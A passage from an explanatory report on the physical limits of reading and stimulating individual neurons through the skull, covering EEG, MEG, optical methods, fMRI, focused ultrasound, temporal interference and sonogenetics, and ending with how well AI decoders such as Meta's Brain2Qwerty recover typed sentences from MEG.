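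The rule about several square centimetres doesn't hold for every kind of signal. Scalp electrodes can pick up ripples, very fast oscillations that may occupy only about a millimetre of cortex. *Scalp ripples as prognostic biomarkers of epileptogenicity in pediatric surgery* reports that scalp recordings and magnetic sensors located them with 79 to 83% precision, judged against electrodes on the brain. But a square millimetre of cortex contains 67,000 neurons, and a ripple recorded at the scalp may combine several small sources that were active at almost the same time.

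EEG could not separate the brain's neurons even if the skull did not interfere with the signal. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that an electrode inside the brain could distinguish about 100 neurons at most, and that existing software can distinguish about ten. The upper limit exists because one voltage trace can carry only a limited number of bits per second. The densest EEG caps in the experiments that Pigorini and colleagues reviewed have 256 electrodes. Even if each worked as well as an electrode inside the brain, together they could distinguish roughly 25,600 neurons, about as many as there are in one cubic millimetre of cortex.

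### Magnetism

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same synaptic currents produce. Bone hardly affects these fields, although Phillips and colleagues point out that it does alter some of the currents that contribute to them. MEG therefore suggests that the picture would still be blurred even if the skull were almost transparent.

The brain's magnetic fields are extremely weak. According to *Biomagnetism*, the brain's strongest rhythm produces about one picotesla (10⁻¹² tesla) outside the head, and the response to a sight or sound produces about a tenth of that. The Earth's field is 500 million times stronger than this response. Conventional MEG sensors must operate at −269 °C, and their insulation keeps them some centimetres from the scalp. Newer sensors that work at room temperature can sit closer, which helps because the field weakens roughly with the square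 of the distance.

Distance also makes neighbouring neurons look alike. Suppose a sensor is 20 millimetres from one neuron and another neuron with the same orientation is 19 micrometres further away. The sensor receives almost the same field from both, with a difference of

2 × 0.019 / 20 ≈ 0.2%

Moving the sensor sideways changes both signals in nearly the same way. To tell the neurons apart, an experimenter would have to measure tiny differences between signals that are already far too weak to detect.

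Estimates of how many neurons a measurable signal requires vary a hundredfold. *A Multimodal Perspective on the Composition of Cortical Oscillations* cites work by Murakami and Okada that puts the number at 50,000 pyramidal cells acting together, or perhaps as few as 10,000. *Practical Fundamentals of Clinical MEG Interpretation in Epilepsy* gives about a million for a response to a stimulus. Much of the disagreement is probably about how much each cell contributes, since 50,000 cells could produce 10 nanoampere-metres only if each contributed ten times as much as Phillips and colleagues assume. The number is also harder to estimate because, as *The brain timewise* explains, currents flowing in opposite directions within the cortex cancel much of each other's field.

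If 10,000 to 500,000 cells together produce a response of 0.1 picotesla, each contributes between 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻¹⁷ tesla on average. Perkowitz describes MEG as detecting fields of femtoteslas (10⁻¹⁵ tesla), so one neuron's field is between a hundred and several thousand times weaker than that.

Averaging repeated trials can recover some weak signals, because random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If 10,000 neurons together are just detectable in one trial, detecting one of them would take 10,000², or 100 million, trials. At one trial a second, the experiment would last more than three years. If it takes 500,000 neurons to produce a detectable signal in one trial, the experiment would last about 8,000 years. The neuron would also have to respond in the same way every time while its neighbours did not respond, since averaging would preserve their signals too.

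Averaging does work for large groups of neurons. Pigorini and colleagues describe hippocampal discharges that were invisible in individual scalp recordings but appeared when researchers averaged many recordings. The researchers knew when to look only because electrodes inside the brain recorded the exact time of each discharge.

Perkowitz gives MEG a spatial resolution of 1 to 2 millimetres. This is best understood as the precision with which researchers can locate the centre of a single strong source under good conditions, not as an ability to separate activity in adjacent patches of that size. *Practical Fundamentals of Clinical MEG Interpretation in Epilepsy* uses a maximum source strength of 1 to 2 nanoampere-metres per square millimetre of cortex, so a typical response of 20 nanoampere-metres must come from at least 10 to 20 square millimetres. MEG is also less sensitive to deep sources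 and to currents that point directly towards or away from the scalp.

### The inverse problem

EEG and MEG share a difficulty that would remain even with perfect sensors. Researchers can write the readings as

y = Ax + n

where x is the activity of every source in the brain, A describes how strongly each source affects each sensor, n is noise and y is the list of readings. Calculating y from x is the forward problem. Researchers want to go the other way, from y to x.

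Suppose researchers divide the cortex into 180,000 patches of one square millimetre and record from 256 sensors, which gives them 256 equations and 180,000 unknowns. At least 179,744 independent patterns of activity have no effect on any reading, and adding any of them to a possible solution gives another that fits equally well. Even this calculation treats each patch of 67,000 neurons as a single source.

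More sensors would reduce the ambiguity but not remove it, because two neighbouring patches with opposite currents can produce almost no field at a distance. Pigorini and colleagues note that structures such as the amygdala may have a closed electric field, meaning that the currents inside them cancel and leave nothing to measure outside.

Researchers choose among the possible solutions by adding assumptions, such as that only a few places are active or that all the currents come from the cortex. This works well if the assumptions are true. An epileptic discharge from one large patch is much easier to locate than the activity behind ordinary thought, which involves many areas at once.

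Errors in A can also misplace the source. *Variation in Reported Human Head Tissue Electrical Conductivity Values* (McCann, Pisano and Beltrachini, 2019) combined measurements from 56 papers and found substantial variation in skull conductivity. According to *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation*, overestimating this conductivity moves the estimated source deeper into the brain, and underestimating it moves the source towards the skull.

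Measuring each person's skull can correct these errors by showing researchers exactly how brain activity reaches the sensors. But it would not supply the missing equations, and researchers can undo the scrambling only if the readings still contain the information.

### Light

Microscopes can follow single neurons in mice and fish, so light might seem a promising way to read a human brain. The obstacle is scattering. Marblestone and colleagues give a scattering length of about 25 to 200 micrometres for visible and near-infrared light in brain tissue, which is the average distance a photon (a particle of light) travels before the tissue deflects it. If the scattering length is ℓ, the fraction of light that crosses a distance L without being deflected is

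exp(−L/ℓ)

The shortest path to the cortex through an adult's scalp and skull is about 10 millimetres. If the scattering length is 0.1 millimetres, the fraction of photons that travel this far undeflected is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A one-watt infrared beam carries roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ photons a second, so one undeflected photon would arrive about every 2 × 10¹⁷ years. The result is very sensitive to the scattering length. At 0.2 millimetres the fraction is e⁻⁵⁰, and a photon would arrive about every 20 minutes. That is still useless for recording spikes, and Perkowitz gives the safe level for near-infrared light as only milliwatts per square centimetre.

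Most of the light is not lost, however. Near-infrared photons can scatter for centimetres inside the head, and some come back out. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses these to measure how much oxygen the blood carries. The photons take many different paths, which limits the image's resolution to about a centimetre. Phillips and colleagues report that denser arrangements of lights and detectors give better images but still lose sensitivity more than 1.5 to 2 centimetres beneath the skull. Methods that also time the photons have reached millimetre resolution.

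Scattering is reversible in principle. A scattering matrix describes how each part of the light entering a piece of tissue contributes to each part of the light leaving it. Scientists who know the matrix can adjust the incoming beam so that its scattered parts arrive in phase at one point and form a sharp focus. Laboratories have done this through materials that scatter light randomly, and some can measure the matrix without placing a detector on the far side.

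Correcting for scattered light is much harder in a living head because the matrix keeps changing. Blood flow alone makes the scattering pattern fluctuate, so the equipment has to measure and correct the light's path again before it changes. Marblestone and colleagues thought the equipment might have to do this faster than the camera takes images. Correction also becomes harder with depth, because fewer photons return and each has scattered more times.

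Even a perfect correction for scattering would not make spikes visible. Neurons barely change in appearance when they fire, so microscopists usually rely on glowing proteins. Perkowitz describes a method that doesn't need these proteins and instead detects small changes in how active tissue scatters infrared light within about 0.1 seconds. The measurements are technically difficult and still combine many cells. A project described in NYU's *Towards a Brain-Computer Interface* planned to use engineered molecules to read signals at a resolution better than 50 micrometres. A cube of human cortex that size contains about three neurons, so even this target would not quite reach single cells. Adding the molecules would also make the interface no longer strictly non-invasive.

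Heat is another limit. In two-photon microscopy, a laser makes an indicator protein glow only where the beam is most intense, which avoids some of the effects of scattering. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that exciting each of a mouse brain's roughly 100 million neurons once every millisecond, with pulses of 0.1 nanojoules, would deliver 10 watts. They estimated that the brain can absorb only about 40 milliwatts before warming by 2 °C. Much brighter indicators could reduce the power to about 100 milliwatts, which is still too high for continuous recording.

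### Blood flow

Functional MRI (fMRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves, which pass easily through the skull. Its main weakness is that it measures neural activity indirectly, through blood oxygen. When neurons in an area become more active, fresh blood flows in and changes the amount of oxygen there. Blood with less oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field slightly more, and the scanner detects the difference.

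The blood response takes one to two seconds and spreads over about a millimetre. A one-millimetre cube of brain tissue contains about 25,700 neurons, and a three-millimetre cube, a common size in older studies, contains about 690,000. If neurons fire once a second on average, a two-second measurement of the smaller cube combines about 51,000 spikes. The blood response would be much the same if different neurons had produced those spikes or if the spikes had come in a different order.

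Marblestone and colleagues estimate that a neuron firing at random five times a second can convey up to 45 bits a second, so 25,700 independent neurons could convey over a million. The scanner records one number for the whole cube every second or two. Real neurons often fire together, so the true figure is lower, but no plausible amount of redundancy would reduce it to what the scanner records.

Scanning faster doesn't solve this. Phillips and colleagues report that some scanners already take several images a second, but the blood still takes seconds to respond. Blood flow is also an indirect measure of neural activity, and *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* describes the relationship between the two as poorly defined.

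MRI could in principle do much better if something other than blood provided the signal. The scanner detects hydrogen nuclei in water, and water molecules drift while it is measuring. Their typical movement in time T is

d = √(6DT)

where D, the rate of diffusion, is about 2,300 square micrometres a second. In 100 milliseconds a molecule drifts about 37 micrometres, and a cube that size contains on average 1.3 neurons. The physical limit on MRI is therefore close to single neurons, though at a speed that would miss the timing of spikes. To approach it, chemists would have to put a substance into the brain that changes the MRI signal when a neuron fires. The scans would also have to become far quicker. In one study that Marblestone and colleagues cite, an anatomical image of fruit fly embryos at a resolution of 20 micrometres took 54 minutes.

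### Ultrasound

Ultrasound can have a short wavelength at a manageable frequency because sound travels much more slowly than light. Its speed in the brain is about 1,500 metres a second, so a 10-megahertz wave is about 0.15 millimetres long. Waves cannot normally resolve details much smaller than their wavelength, so imaging single cells takes about 100 megahertz.

Higher-frequency ultrasound fades faster, especially in bone. Marblestone and colleagues give losses of 0.5 decibels per centimetre per megahertz in brain tissue and 22 in bone. Each 10-decibel loss cuts power tenfold. The following figures are for a single crossing and assume that losses rise in proportion to frequency.

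| Frequency | Wavelength in the brain | Loss in 1 cm of brain | Loss in 5 mm of bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | 1.5 mm | 0.5 dB | 11 dB |
| 10 MHz | 0.15 mm | 5 dB | 110 dB |
| 100 MHz | 0.015 mm | 50 dB | 1,100 dB |

Ultrasound has to cross the bone twice to return as an echo. At 100 megahertz, a single crossing reduces its power by a factor of 10¹¹⁰, so nothing measurable would return. Marblestone and colleagues mention imaging with a range of 80 decibels between the strongest and weakest signals. If loss in the bone alone used up that whole range, the highest usable frequency would be about 3.6 megahertz, with a wavelength of 0.4 millimetres. A cube one wavelength on each side contains about 1,800 neurons. Thinner bone would allow a higher frequency, but still far below 100 megahertz.

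The skull also distorts the waves that do get through, because sound travels faster in bone than in soft tissue. Suppose the speeds are 2,900 and 1,540 metres a second, and the skull is one millimetre thicker in one place than in another. The part of a 1-megahertz wave that crosses the thicker bone gets ahead by

10⁶ × 0.001 × (1/1,540 − 1/2,900) ≈ 0.3 of a cycle

At 1 megahertz, about 1.6 millimetres of extra bone shifts a sound wave by half a cycle, so that it cancels an equally strong wave that passed through thinner bone. An image therefore blurs if the equipment assumes that the skull is the same thickness everywhere. Technicians can correct this error by measuring the skull's shape and the speed of sound in it, then delaying each part of the wave by the right amount. The correction must be more exact at higher frequencies, since a millimetre of bone shifts a 10-megahertz wave by three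 cycles. It cannot restore the power that the bone has absorbed.

Functional ultrasound, like fMRI, measures blood instead of spikes. Zhang (2026) gives its resolution as about 100 micrometres, and a cube that wide contains about 26 neurons. Images arrive every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but the blood's response limits the effective time resolution to one to two seconds. Ultrasound with a wavelength of 100 micrometres has a frequency of about 15 megahertz, and 5 millimetres of bone would weaken it by 165 decibels in each direction. Images this fine therefore need an opening in the skull or unusually thin bone. The monkey experiments that Perkowitz describes used a small port in the skull.

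### What has changed since 2013

Marblestone and colleagues asked what it would take to record every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second, which is harder than reading a single neuron. They considered both implants and sensors outside the head, and concluded that every existing method needed to improve by orders of magnitude. They called their estimates first approximations and did not claim that the laws of physics rule out such a recording.

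They assumed 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, but Kanari and colleagues have since given 137,600 for the temporal cortex. At the higher density, an electrode that can detect spikes from 130 micrometres away has about 1,270 mouse neurons within range instead of about 850. In human cortex it would have only about 240, so they would be easier to tell apart. But the human cortex is so much larger that covering all of it at a spacing of 150 micrometres would take about 140 million electrodes.

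Recording from inside the brain has improved a great deal. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electrodes could record about 250 neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 electrodes could record several thousand, and methods that film voltage changes directly had gone from hundreds of neurons to tens of thousands. Even so, no method had captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. All these methods place the sensor close to the neurons or use an animal with transparent or exposed tissue.

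Progress from outside the head has been slower, mainly because better equipment cannot change how quickly blood responds or how far a neuron's field reaches. Magnetic sensors no longer need extreme cold, and optical methods can now time individual photons. Phillips and colleagues also describe attempts to use gigahertz radio waves to detect changes in the electrical properties of tissue when neurons fire. Researchers still have to show that these measurements come from a small enough area and can be made without exposing people to too much radiation. An obvious difficulty is that the waves are far longer than a neuron, even though they shorten inside tissue. Marblestone and colleagues give a wavelength of about 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz.

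### The methods compared

The table gives typical figures for recording from people, though those for the finest ultrasound images are for recording through an opening in the skull. The meaning of spatial detail depends on the method. For fMRI, it is roughly the size of the area that the blood response blurs together. For MEG, it is how precisely researchers can locate one strong source.

| Channel | Signal measured | Spatial detail | Delay | Limiting obstacle |
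|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (EEG) | Voltage from synaptic currents | Usually several square centimetres of cortex, or tens of millions of neurons | Milliseconds | Averaging and the inverse problem, made worse by the skull |
| Magnetism (MEG) | Magnetic field from synaptic currents | 1–2 mm for the centre of one strong source; the signal needs 10,000 to a million neurons | Milliseconds | Averaging, distance and the inverse problem |
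| Light (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood | About 1 cm, mostly within 2 cm of the skull | Seconds | Scattering and the slow blood response |
| Blood flow (fMRI) | Oxygen in the blood | About 1 mm, or 25,700 neurons in a cube that size | 1–2 seconds or more | Averaging by the blood supply |
| Ultrasound | Blood volume | About 0.1 mm through an opening, or 26 neurons in a cube that size; coarser through bone | 1–2 seconds | Attenuation in bone and the slow blood response |

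## Can single neurons be stimulated through the skull?

Nobody can yet stimulate one chosen neuron through an intact human skull. One of the most precise devices tested on healthy people focuses ultrasound into about three cubic millimetres, a volume that holds roughly 77,000 neurons in human cortex.

Stimulating the brain, which engineers often call "writing" to it, is a separate problem from reading. A researcher who records a blurred signal can sometimes separate its sources afterwards by calculation, but stimulation can't be corrected this way because energy that reaches the wrong neurons has already changed them. Writing to one neuron requires energy that reaches it, changes its activity in a known way (for example, by causing one extra spike) and spares its neighbours, the nearest of which is about 19 micrometres away. Writing has the advantage that the experimenter supplies the energy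 and doesn't depend on a neuron's own faint signals.

### Magnetic pulses and weak currents

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, an experimenter holds a coil against the scalp and sends a brief pulse of current through it. The changing magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric current in the brain strong enough to make neurons fire. The field weakens with distance from the coil, so any pulse that reaches a deep structure affects the cortex above it more strongly. Even a well-focused coil affects at least about a square centimetre of cortex. That area contains about 6.7 million neurons, though only some of them fire.

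Magnetic stimulation has the best medical results of the methods in this section. Hamers reports in *Non-invasive brain stimulation opens new ways to study and treat the brain* that a Stanford protocol produced remission in nearly 80% of patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. Stimulation can evidently be useful without being precise. Researchers still don't know exactly how magnetic stimulation works or why some patients don't respond.

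Transcranial direct current stimulation uses a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp. It slightly changes the voltage across neurons' membranes, which makes them more or less likely to fire but doesn't usually trigger firing. The equipment is cheap and portable, but the current spreads through centimetres of tissue, and the affected region has no clear edge.

### Temporal interference

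Temporal interference is an attempt to reach deep structures with currents from the scalp. One pair of electrodes delivers a current that alternates 2,000 times a second, and another pair delivers one at 2,010. Where the two are equally strong, they add up to

sin(2π·2000t) + sin(2π·2010t) = 2 cos(2π·5t) · sin(2π·2005t)

The result is a fast current whose strength rises and falls ten times a second. Neurons respond poorly to the fast currents but may follow this slow beat, which is strongest where the currents overlap. Experimenters try to position the electrodes so that the overlap is deep in the brain.

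The combined current contains no ten-hertz component, so a neuron that only smoothed out fast changes would not respond to it. *Population-level insights into temporal interference for focused deep brain neuromodulation* attributes the response partly to rectification, in which the membrane reacts more strongly to current in one direction than the other. According to *Novel NIBS in psychiatry*, the method is more specific than ordinary weak currents but less specific than magnetic pulses or ultrasound, and it needs more current to have the same direct effect on neurons.

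Temporal interference can make mice move, but human brains are much larger and harder to stimulate this way. In June 2023, Iszak, Gronemann and colleagues wrote in *Why Temporal Inference Stimulation May Fail in the Human Brain* that the method lacked direct evidence of usefulness in living people. Two experiments published that October provided some evidence. In *Non-invasive temporal interference electrical stimulation of the human hippocampus*, researchers measured the currents in a cadaver, then changed hippocampal activity in healthy people and improved the accuracy of their memories. In *Noninvasive theta-burst stimulation of the human striatum enhances striatal activity*, stimulation improved the learning of a movement task, especially in older people.

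*Mapping and modulating brain dynamics in aging and neurodegeneration* describes an experiment that used electrodes in macaques to record individual neurons, whose activity functional MRI and memory tests cannot show. A 20-hertz beat changed when neurons fired but not how often they fired overall. This is much weaker control than causing a chosen spike. The beat can also be stronger in the cortex than at the deep target, so researchers need to record from both.

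### The size of an ultrasound focus

Focused ultrasound works like a lens. Sound waves enter the head over a wide area and converge on one place, where they are much stronger than in the tissue they crossed on the way. The focus is usually shaped like a cigar. If it is 3 millimetres wide and 15 long, its volume is

(π/6) × 3 × 3 × 15 ≈ 71 cubic millimetres

At 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, the focus contains about 1.8 million neurons. The boundary of a focus is usually where the intensity has dropped to half its peak, so neurons just outside it still receive almost half the peak intensity.

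The focus can be larger or smaller than this. *Simultaneous acoustic stimulation of human primary and secondary somatosensory cortices* describes a focus 6 millimetres wide and 38 long. Martin, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*, achieved a much smaller one using a helmet with 256 transducers. They calculated the signal for each transducer from a CT scan of the person's skull, to correct for how bone distorts sound.

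| Frequency | Width and length of focus | Volume | Neurons, at cortical density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 kHz | 6 × 38 mm | 716 mm³ | 18 million |
| Worked example | 3 × 15 mm | 71 mm³ | 1.8 million |
| 555 kHz (helmet) | 1.3 × 3.4 mm | 3 mm³ | 77,000 |

A better helmet could not shrink the focus much further at the same frequency. At 555 kilohertz, sound in the brain has a wavelength of 2.7 millimetres, and the focus is already only half that wide. A focus 19 micrometres wide would require a frequency of about 40 megahertz. No usable sound would then reach the brain, because 5 millimetres of skull would weaken it by more than 400 decibels at the loss rate that Marblestone and colleagues give for bone.

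Without bone in the way, ultrasound can come close to single-cell precision. In *Patch clamp recordings of action potentials from pyramidal neuron in hippocampus CA1*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) focused 18.4-megahertz ultrasound to a spot 46 micrometres wide in slices of brain tissue, at a depth of 0.4 millimetres.

Even a perfect focus would be hard to keep on one cell. Martin and colleagues made each participant a close-fitting mask, but heads still moved by an average of 0.25 millimetres during scans, which is 13 times the distance between neighbouring neurons.

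### Does ultrasound stimulate neurons or the ears?

Martin and colleagues aimed their ultrasound helmet at the lateral geniculate nucleus, which lies deep in the brain, has a volume of about 80 cubic millimetres and passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Seven people watched a flickering checkerboard in an MRI scanner. When the ultrasound was on, the visual cortex on the stimulated side responded more strongly, while the response on the other side didn't change.

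Some kinds of effect attributed to ultrasound stimulation could have been caused by the subject hearing it. Ultrasound is too high-pitched to hear, but equipment often switches it on and off at an audible rate. Braun, Blackmore and colleagues (2020), in *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation in humans is associated with an auditory confound*, found that people can hear this pulsing and that another sound can mask it.

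Kop, Shamli Oghli and colleagues (2024), in *Auditory confounds can drive online effects of transcranial ultrasonic stimulation in humans*, tested one of the most reliable findings in the field: ultrasound aimed at the motor cortex weakens the muscle twitch that a magnetic pulse causes. In four experiments at three institutions, they reproduced the effect, but they also got it when they aimed the ultrasound elsewhere or played a sound without ultrasound. Stronger ultrasound made no significant difference. They concluded that the sound accompanying the ultrasound cued people to hold back their movements.

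This result overturns one well-known effect, but it doesn't show that every other effect comes from hearing. Martin and colleagues compared ultrasound with no ultrasound, and participants might have been able to tell the two apart. But in three participants they also aimed at a different target, an average of 23 millimetres away, and the visual cortex did not respond. A general reaction to sound would also be unlikely to affect the visual cortex on only one side.

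Newer work by one of the field's critics strengthens the case. *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain* (Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a double-blind study of 24 adults. Compared with control stimulation, ultrasound aimed at the lateral geniculate nucleus increased the response there and in the part of the visual cortex that receives its signals. The team also used MRI to measure how far the ultrasound moved the tissue. People whose tissue moved more showed larger effects, which is hard to explain by participants hearing the stimulation.

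Other experiments have reported changes in behaviour. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* describes an experiment that targeted a deep structure involved in reward. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation enhances semantic memory*, researchers targeted the front of the temporal lobe and used a fluid-filled cavity in the brain as a control. This is a good control because it exposes people to similar ultrasound without targeting neurons.

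### Predicting what the ultrasound will do

Ultrasound probably affects neurons mainly by pushing on them. The wave moves tissue by nanometres to micrometres and stretches cell membranes, which opens channels that let charged atoms through. *Ultrasound neuromodulation in brain disorders* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and finds no single "ultrasound receptor". In cultured mouse neurons, removing a channel called TRPC6 almost eliminated the response to ultrasound, and restoring the channel brought it back. TRPC6 excites neurons, but ultrasound can also open potassium channels, which make neurons less active. Ultrasound also acts on astrocytes, support cells that can then influence nearby neurons. A rival theory is that tiny gas pockets form inside the membrane and change its electrical properties, but there is little direct evidence for it.

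An experimenter therefore can't tell from the pressure alone whether ultrasound will excite or inhibit a neuron. In a second experiment, Martin and colleagues gave four people 80 seconds of ultrasound in a different pattern of pulses. This time the response of the visual cortex fell and stayed lower for at least 40 minutes. The researchers had not predicted the direction of the change.

The dose is also uncertain. Kop and colleagues found in 2026 that the intensity they calculated for each person's brain did not predict either the movement of the tissue or the size of the response. Measuring the movement in each person may resolve this uncertainty, but only for the average dose across many cells.

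Researchers also disagree about whether pulse timing can select particular types of neuron. *Parameter-dependent cell-type specific effects of transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation* (Ramachandran, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that types responded differently in awake rodents. *Ultrasound pulse repetition frequency preferentially activates different neuron populations* (Sherman, Bortz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 10, 40 and 140 pulses a second activated different neurons in awake mice, but that the differences did not depend on neuron type. These rates are much lower than those in most experiments, so both results could be right. Even if pulse timing can change which mixture of neurons is activated, that is still far from activating a single chosen neuron.

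### Adding genes or particles

Another approach is to make chosen neurons respond to energy that has little effect on their neighbours. In optogenetics, a virus delivers the gene for a light-sensitive channel, and light then activates the neurons that produce the channel. Experimenters can control single cells this way in transparent animals or exposed tissue. Deeper in the brain, they usually need an implanted light source because tissue scatters light. Hamers describes two ways to avoid the implant, both still being tested in rodents. One uses channels that respond to infrared light, which penetrates further, and the other uses particles that glow when ultrasound reaches them.

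Magnetic nanoparticles respond to a field that passes easily through the head. An alternating field heats the particles, or a changing field pulls or twists them, and this opens nearby ion channels that are sensitive to heat or force. The field covers a large area, so precision depends on where the particles are and which cells have the channels.

Sonogenetics does the same with ultrasound. In *Targeted Mechanogenetics to Modulate Specific Deep Neural Circuits* (2026), Hou, Jing and colleagues injected mice with a virus carrying the gene for MscL, a channel that opens when the membrane stretches. The virus targeted excitatory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, which helps to control feeding. Three weeks later they injected gas-filled protein shells into the same place to strengthen the ultrasound's effect. When they switched on a small transducer on each mouse's head, the mice ate less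 and spent less time near food. Mice that had only the channel or only the shells behaved normally, and blocking one of the hypothalamus's outgoing connections reversed the effect.

The behaviour was specific, but the selection of cells was much less so. A chemical marker of recent activity appeared in 24.7% of the cells with the added channel and 10.8% of those without it. If a tenth of the cells in the area had the channel, about 80% of the active cells would be untargeted. If half had it, about 30% would be. Some of these untargeted cells would have been active without stimulation.

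Even if ultrasound activated only the neurons with the channel, it would still be a problem to address them one at a time, because every such neuron responds when the ultrasound reaches it. A three-cubic-millimetre focus would contain just one of them on average only if one in 77,000 neurons had the channel. The experimenter could then control that neuron but none of the others around it.

These methods are not strictly non-invasive, since they put genes or particles into the brain. Hou and colleagues injected theirs directly into the brain. Delivering genes with a virus that travels through the bloodstream would avoid brain surgery, but it would still be gene therapy.

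### What stimulation is for in each route

Copying a brain from preserved tissue doesn't require stimulating it. Stimulation is useful earlier, for ruling out models that match the recordings but have the wrong parameters. Researchers can do most of this in animals, with light or electrodes close to the cells, as they did with the worm, so the human skull is an obstacle mainly if human neurons follow different rules from animal neurons.

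Stimulating whole regions through the skull could still provide a rough test of a finished human emulation, though many wrong models might pass. The emulation should predict how the visual cortex reacts when ultrasound reaches the lateral geniculate nucleus. Regional stimulation could be more useful for brain-derived AI, because a builder wants to know what a structure contributes and may not need to know what each cell does. Martin and colleagues argue that their method would let researchers test cause and effect in deep structures, where they have mostly relied on correlations.

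Linking a person to an AI is a different goal, and it requires stimulating the brain if the AI is to send information there directly instead of through a screen or a voice. OpenAI explained its investment in the start-up Merge Labs by saying that brain interfaces would let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI" (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound and to connect with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes". The start-up describes this as "much less invasive" than current implants, which is a more modest aim than a non-invasive interface. In October 2026, Zhang said that ultrasound systems that both read and stimulate the brain were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

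## How much have new sensors and AI decoding recovered from outside the head?

A computer can now reconstruct about six in ten of the words a person types, using only a magnetic scanner around the head. Nobody has recorded an individual neuron that way, but the computer doesn't need to tell neurons apart. It uses a decoder, a program trained on many recordings of brain activity paired with what the person was doing at the time. The decoder learns which blurred patterns of activity go with which letters, words or pictures. It infers content from a coarse signal, whereas a new sensor would make the signal finer.

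Typing shows how little a decoder has to recover. In Meta's first experiment people pressed about 152 keys a minute, and the program chose among 29 possible characters each time. A key press therefore carried at most

log₂ 29 ≈ 4.9 bits

or about 12 bits a second. By the estimate of Marblestone and colleagues, one neuron firing five times a second can convey up to 45. Even perfect decoding of everything a person types would recover less information than a single neuron can carry.

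### Typed sentences

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Meta's decoder, Brain2Qwerty. The researchers recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain for about an hour per session, using EEG, MEG or, for five of them, both. Each participant read a short Spanish sentence one word at a time, waited 1.5 seconds and typed it from memory, with no letters on the screen.

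The program used half a second of recording around each key press. One neural network predicted the letter, a second revised the predictions using the rest of the sentence, and a language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia adjusted the result to favour likely letter sequences.

Decoded text is usually scored by its character error rate, which is the number of letters someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the text, divided by its length. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026), which gives the final figures from *Nature Neuroscience*, reports an average of 29% with MEG and 18% for the best participant. With EEG the average was 65%.

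Lévy and colleagues tested the program on new sentences, but only with people whose data they had used to train it. The test was also narrow, covering about 13 sentences, a tenth of the 128 different ones in the study.

The decoder picks up mostly finger movement. Its wrong guesses tended to be letters close to the right one on the keyboard. It also needed the exact time of every key press, which a paralysed person could not supply.

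*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which works without those times. Nine people typed 22,000 English sentences over ten hours each in an MEG scanner. The word error rate, which counts wrong words instead of wrong letters, averaged 39% and was 22% for the best participant.

*Text Without Typing* reports that more data cut the character error rate of the network that reads the brain signal from roughly 50% with 20 hours of recordings to 25% with all 90. The Meta team describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data removes about the same amount of error, here about 11 or 12 percentage points. If that trend continued, it would reach zero errors at around 400 hours, so it must flatten before then, though nobody knows where.

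Training on several people also helped. For the median participant, word error was 66.5% when the program was trained on that person alone and 47.8% when it was trained on all nine. If the second figure describes the same system as the 39% average, more than half the participants did worse than that average. Each person's own recordings were part of the training, so the result doesn't show how well the program would work on new people.

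Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls the system "capable of real-time sentence decoding", but The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* reports that it does not yet run in real time. The article also reports that half the sensors gave nearly the full performance, which suggests that adding more of the same kind would help little. The team used an existing language model to improve the decoder. Three agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 found better training settings, although most of their runs crashed when researchers gave them an open-ended task.

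Non-invasive decoding still lags far behind implants. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes two people who type by attempting finger movements while electrodes record inside their brains. One reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Their devices needed as few as 30 sentences for calibration, compared with about 2,400 per person for Brain2Qwerty, whose volunteers could all move their fingers.

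### What the language model fills in

In one of Lévy and colleagues' examples, the text improves at each stage. The person typed LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The first network produced LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS, which is mostly unreadable. The second produced LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS. NUMEIOS is not a Spanish word, but it is one letter away from NUMEROS. The language model then corrected the whole sentence.

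In another case the participant typed EK BENEFUCUI for EL BENEFICIO, but the program produced the correct phrase. Part of that correction must have come from knowledge of Spanish.

This is legitimate, in the same way that people use context to follow speech in a noisy room. But a stronger language model can also replace the signal. The Decoder compares three versions of the second Brain2Qwerty:

| Version | Wrong words | Wrong characters |
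|---|---|---|
| Brain signal only | 55% | 28% |
| With letter statistics, as in the first version | 43% | 26% |
| With Qwen3, a large language model | 39% | 31% |

Qwen3 gets more words right and more letters wrong, because it writes a fluent sentence even when the brain signal contains little usable information. One participant's target was "cars are not allowed on this road", and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". A patient's family could not tell from the text alone that this sentence was made up.

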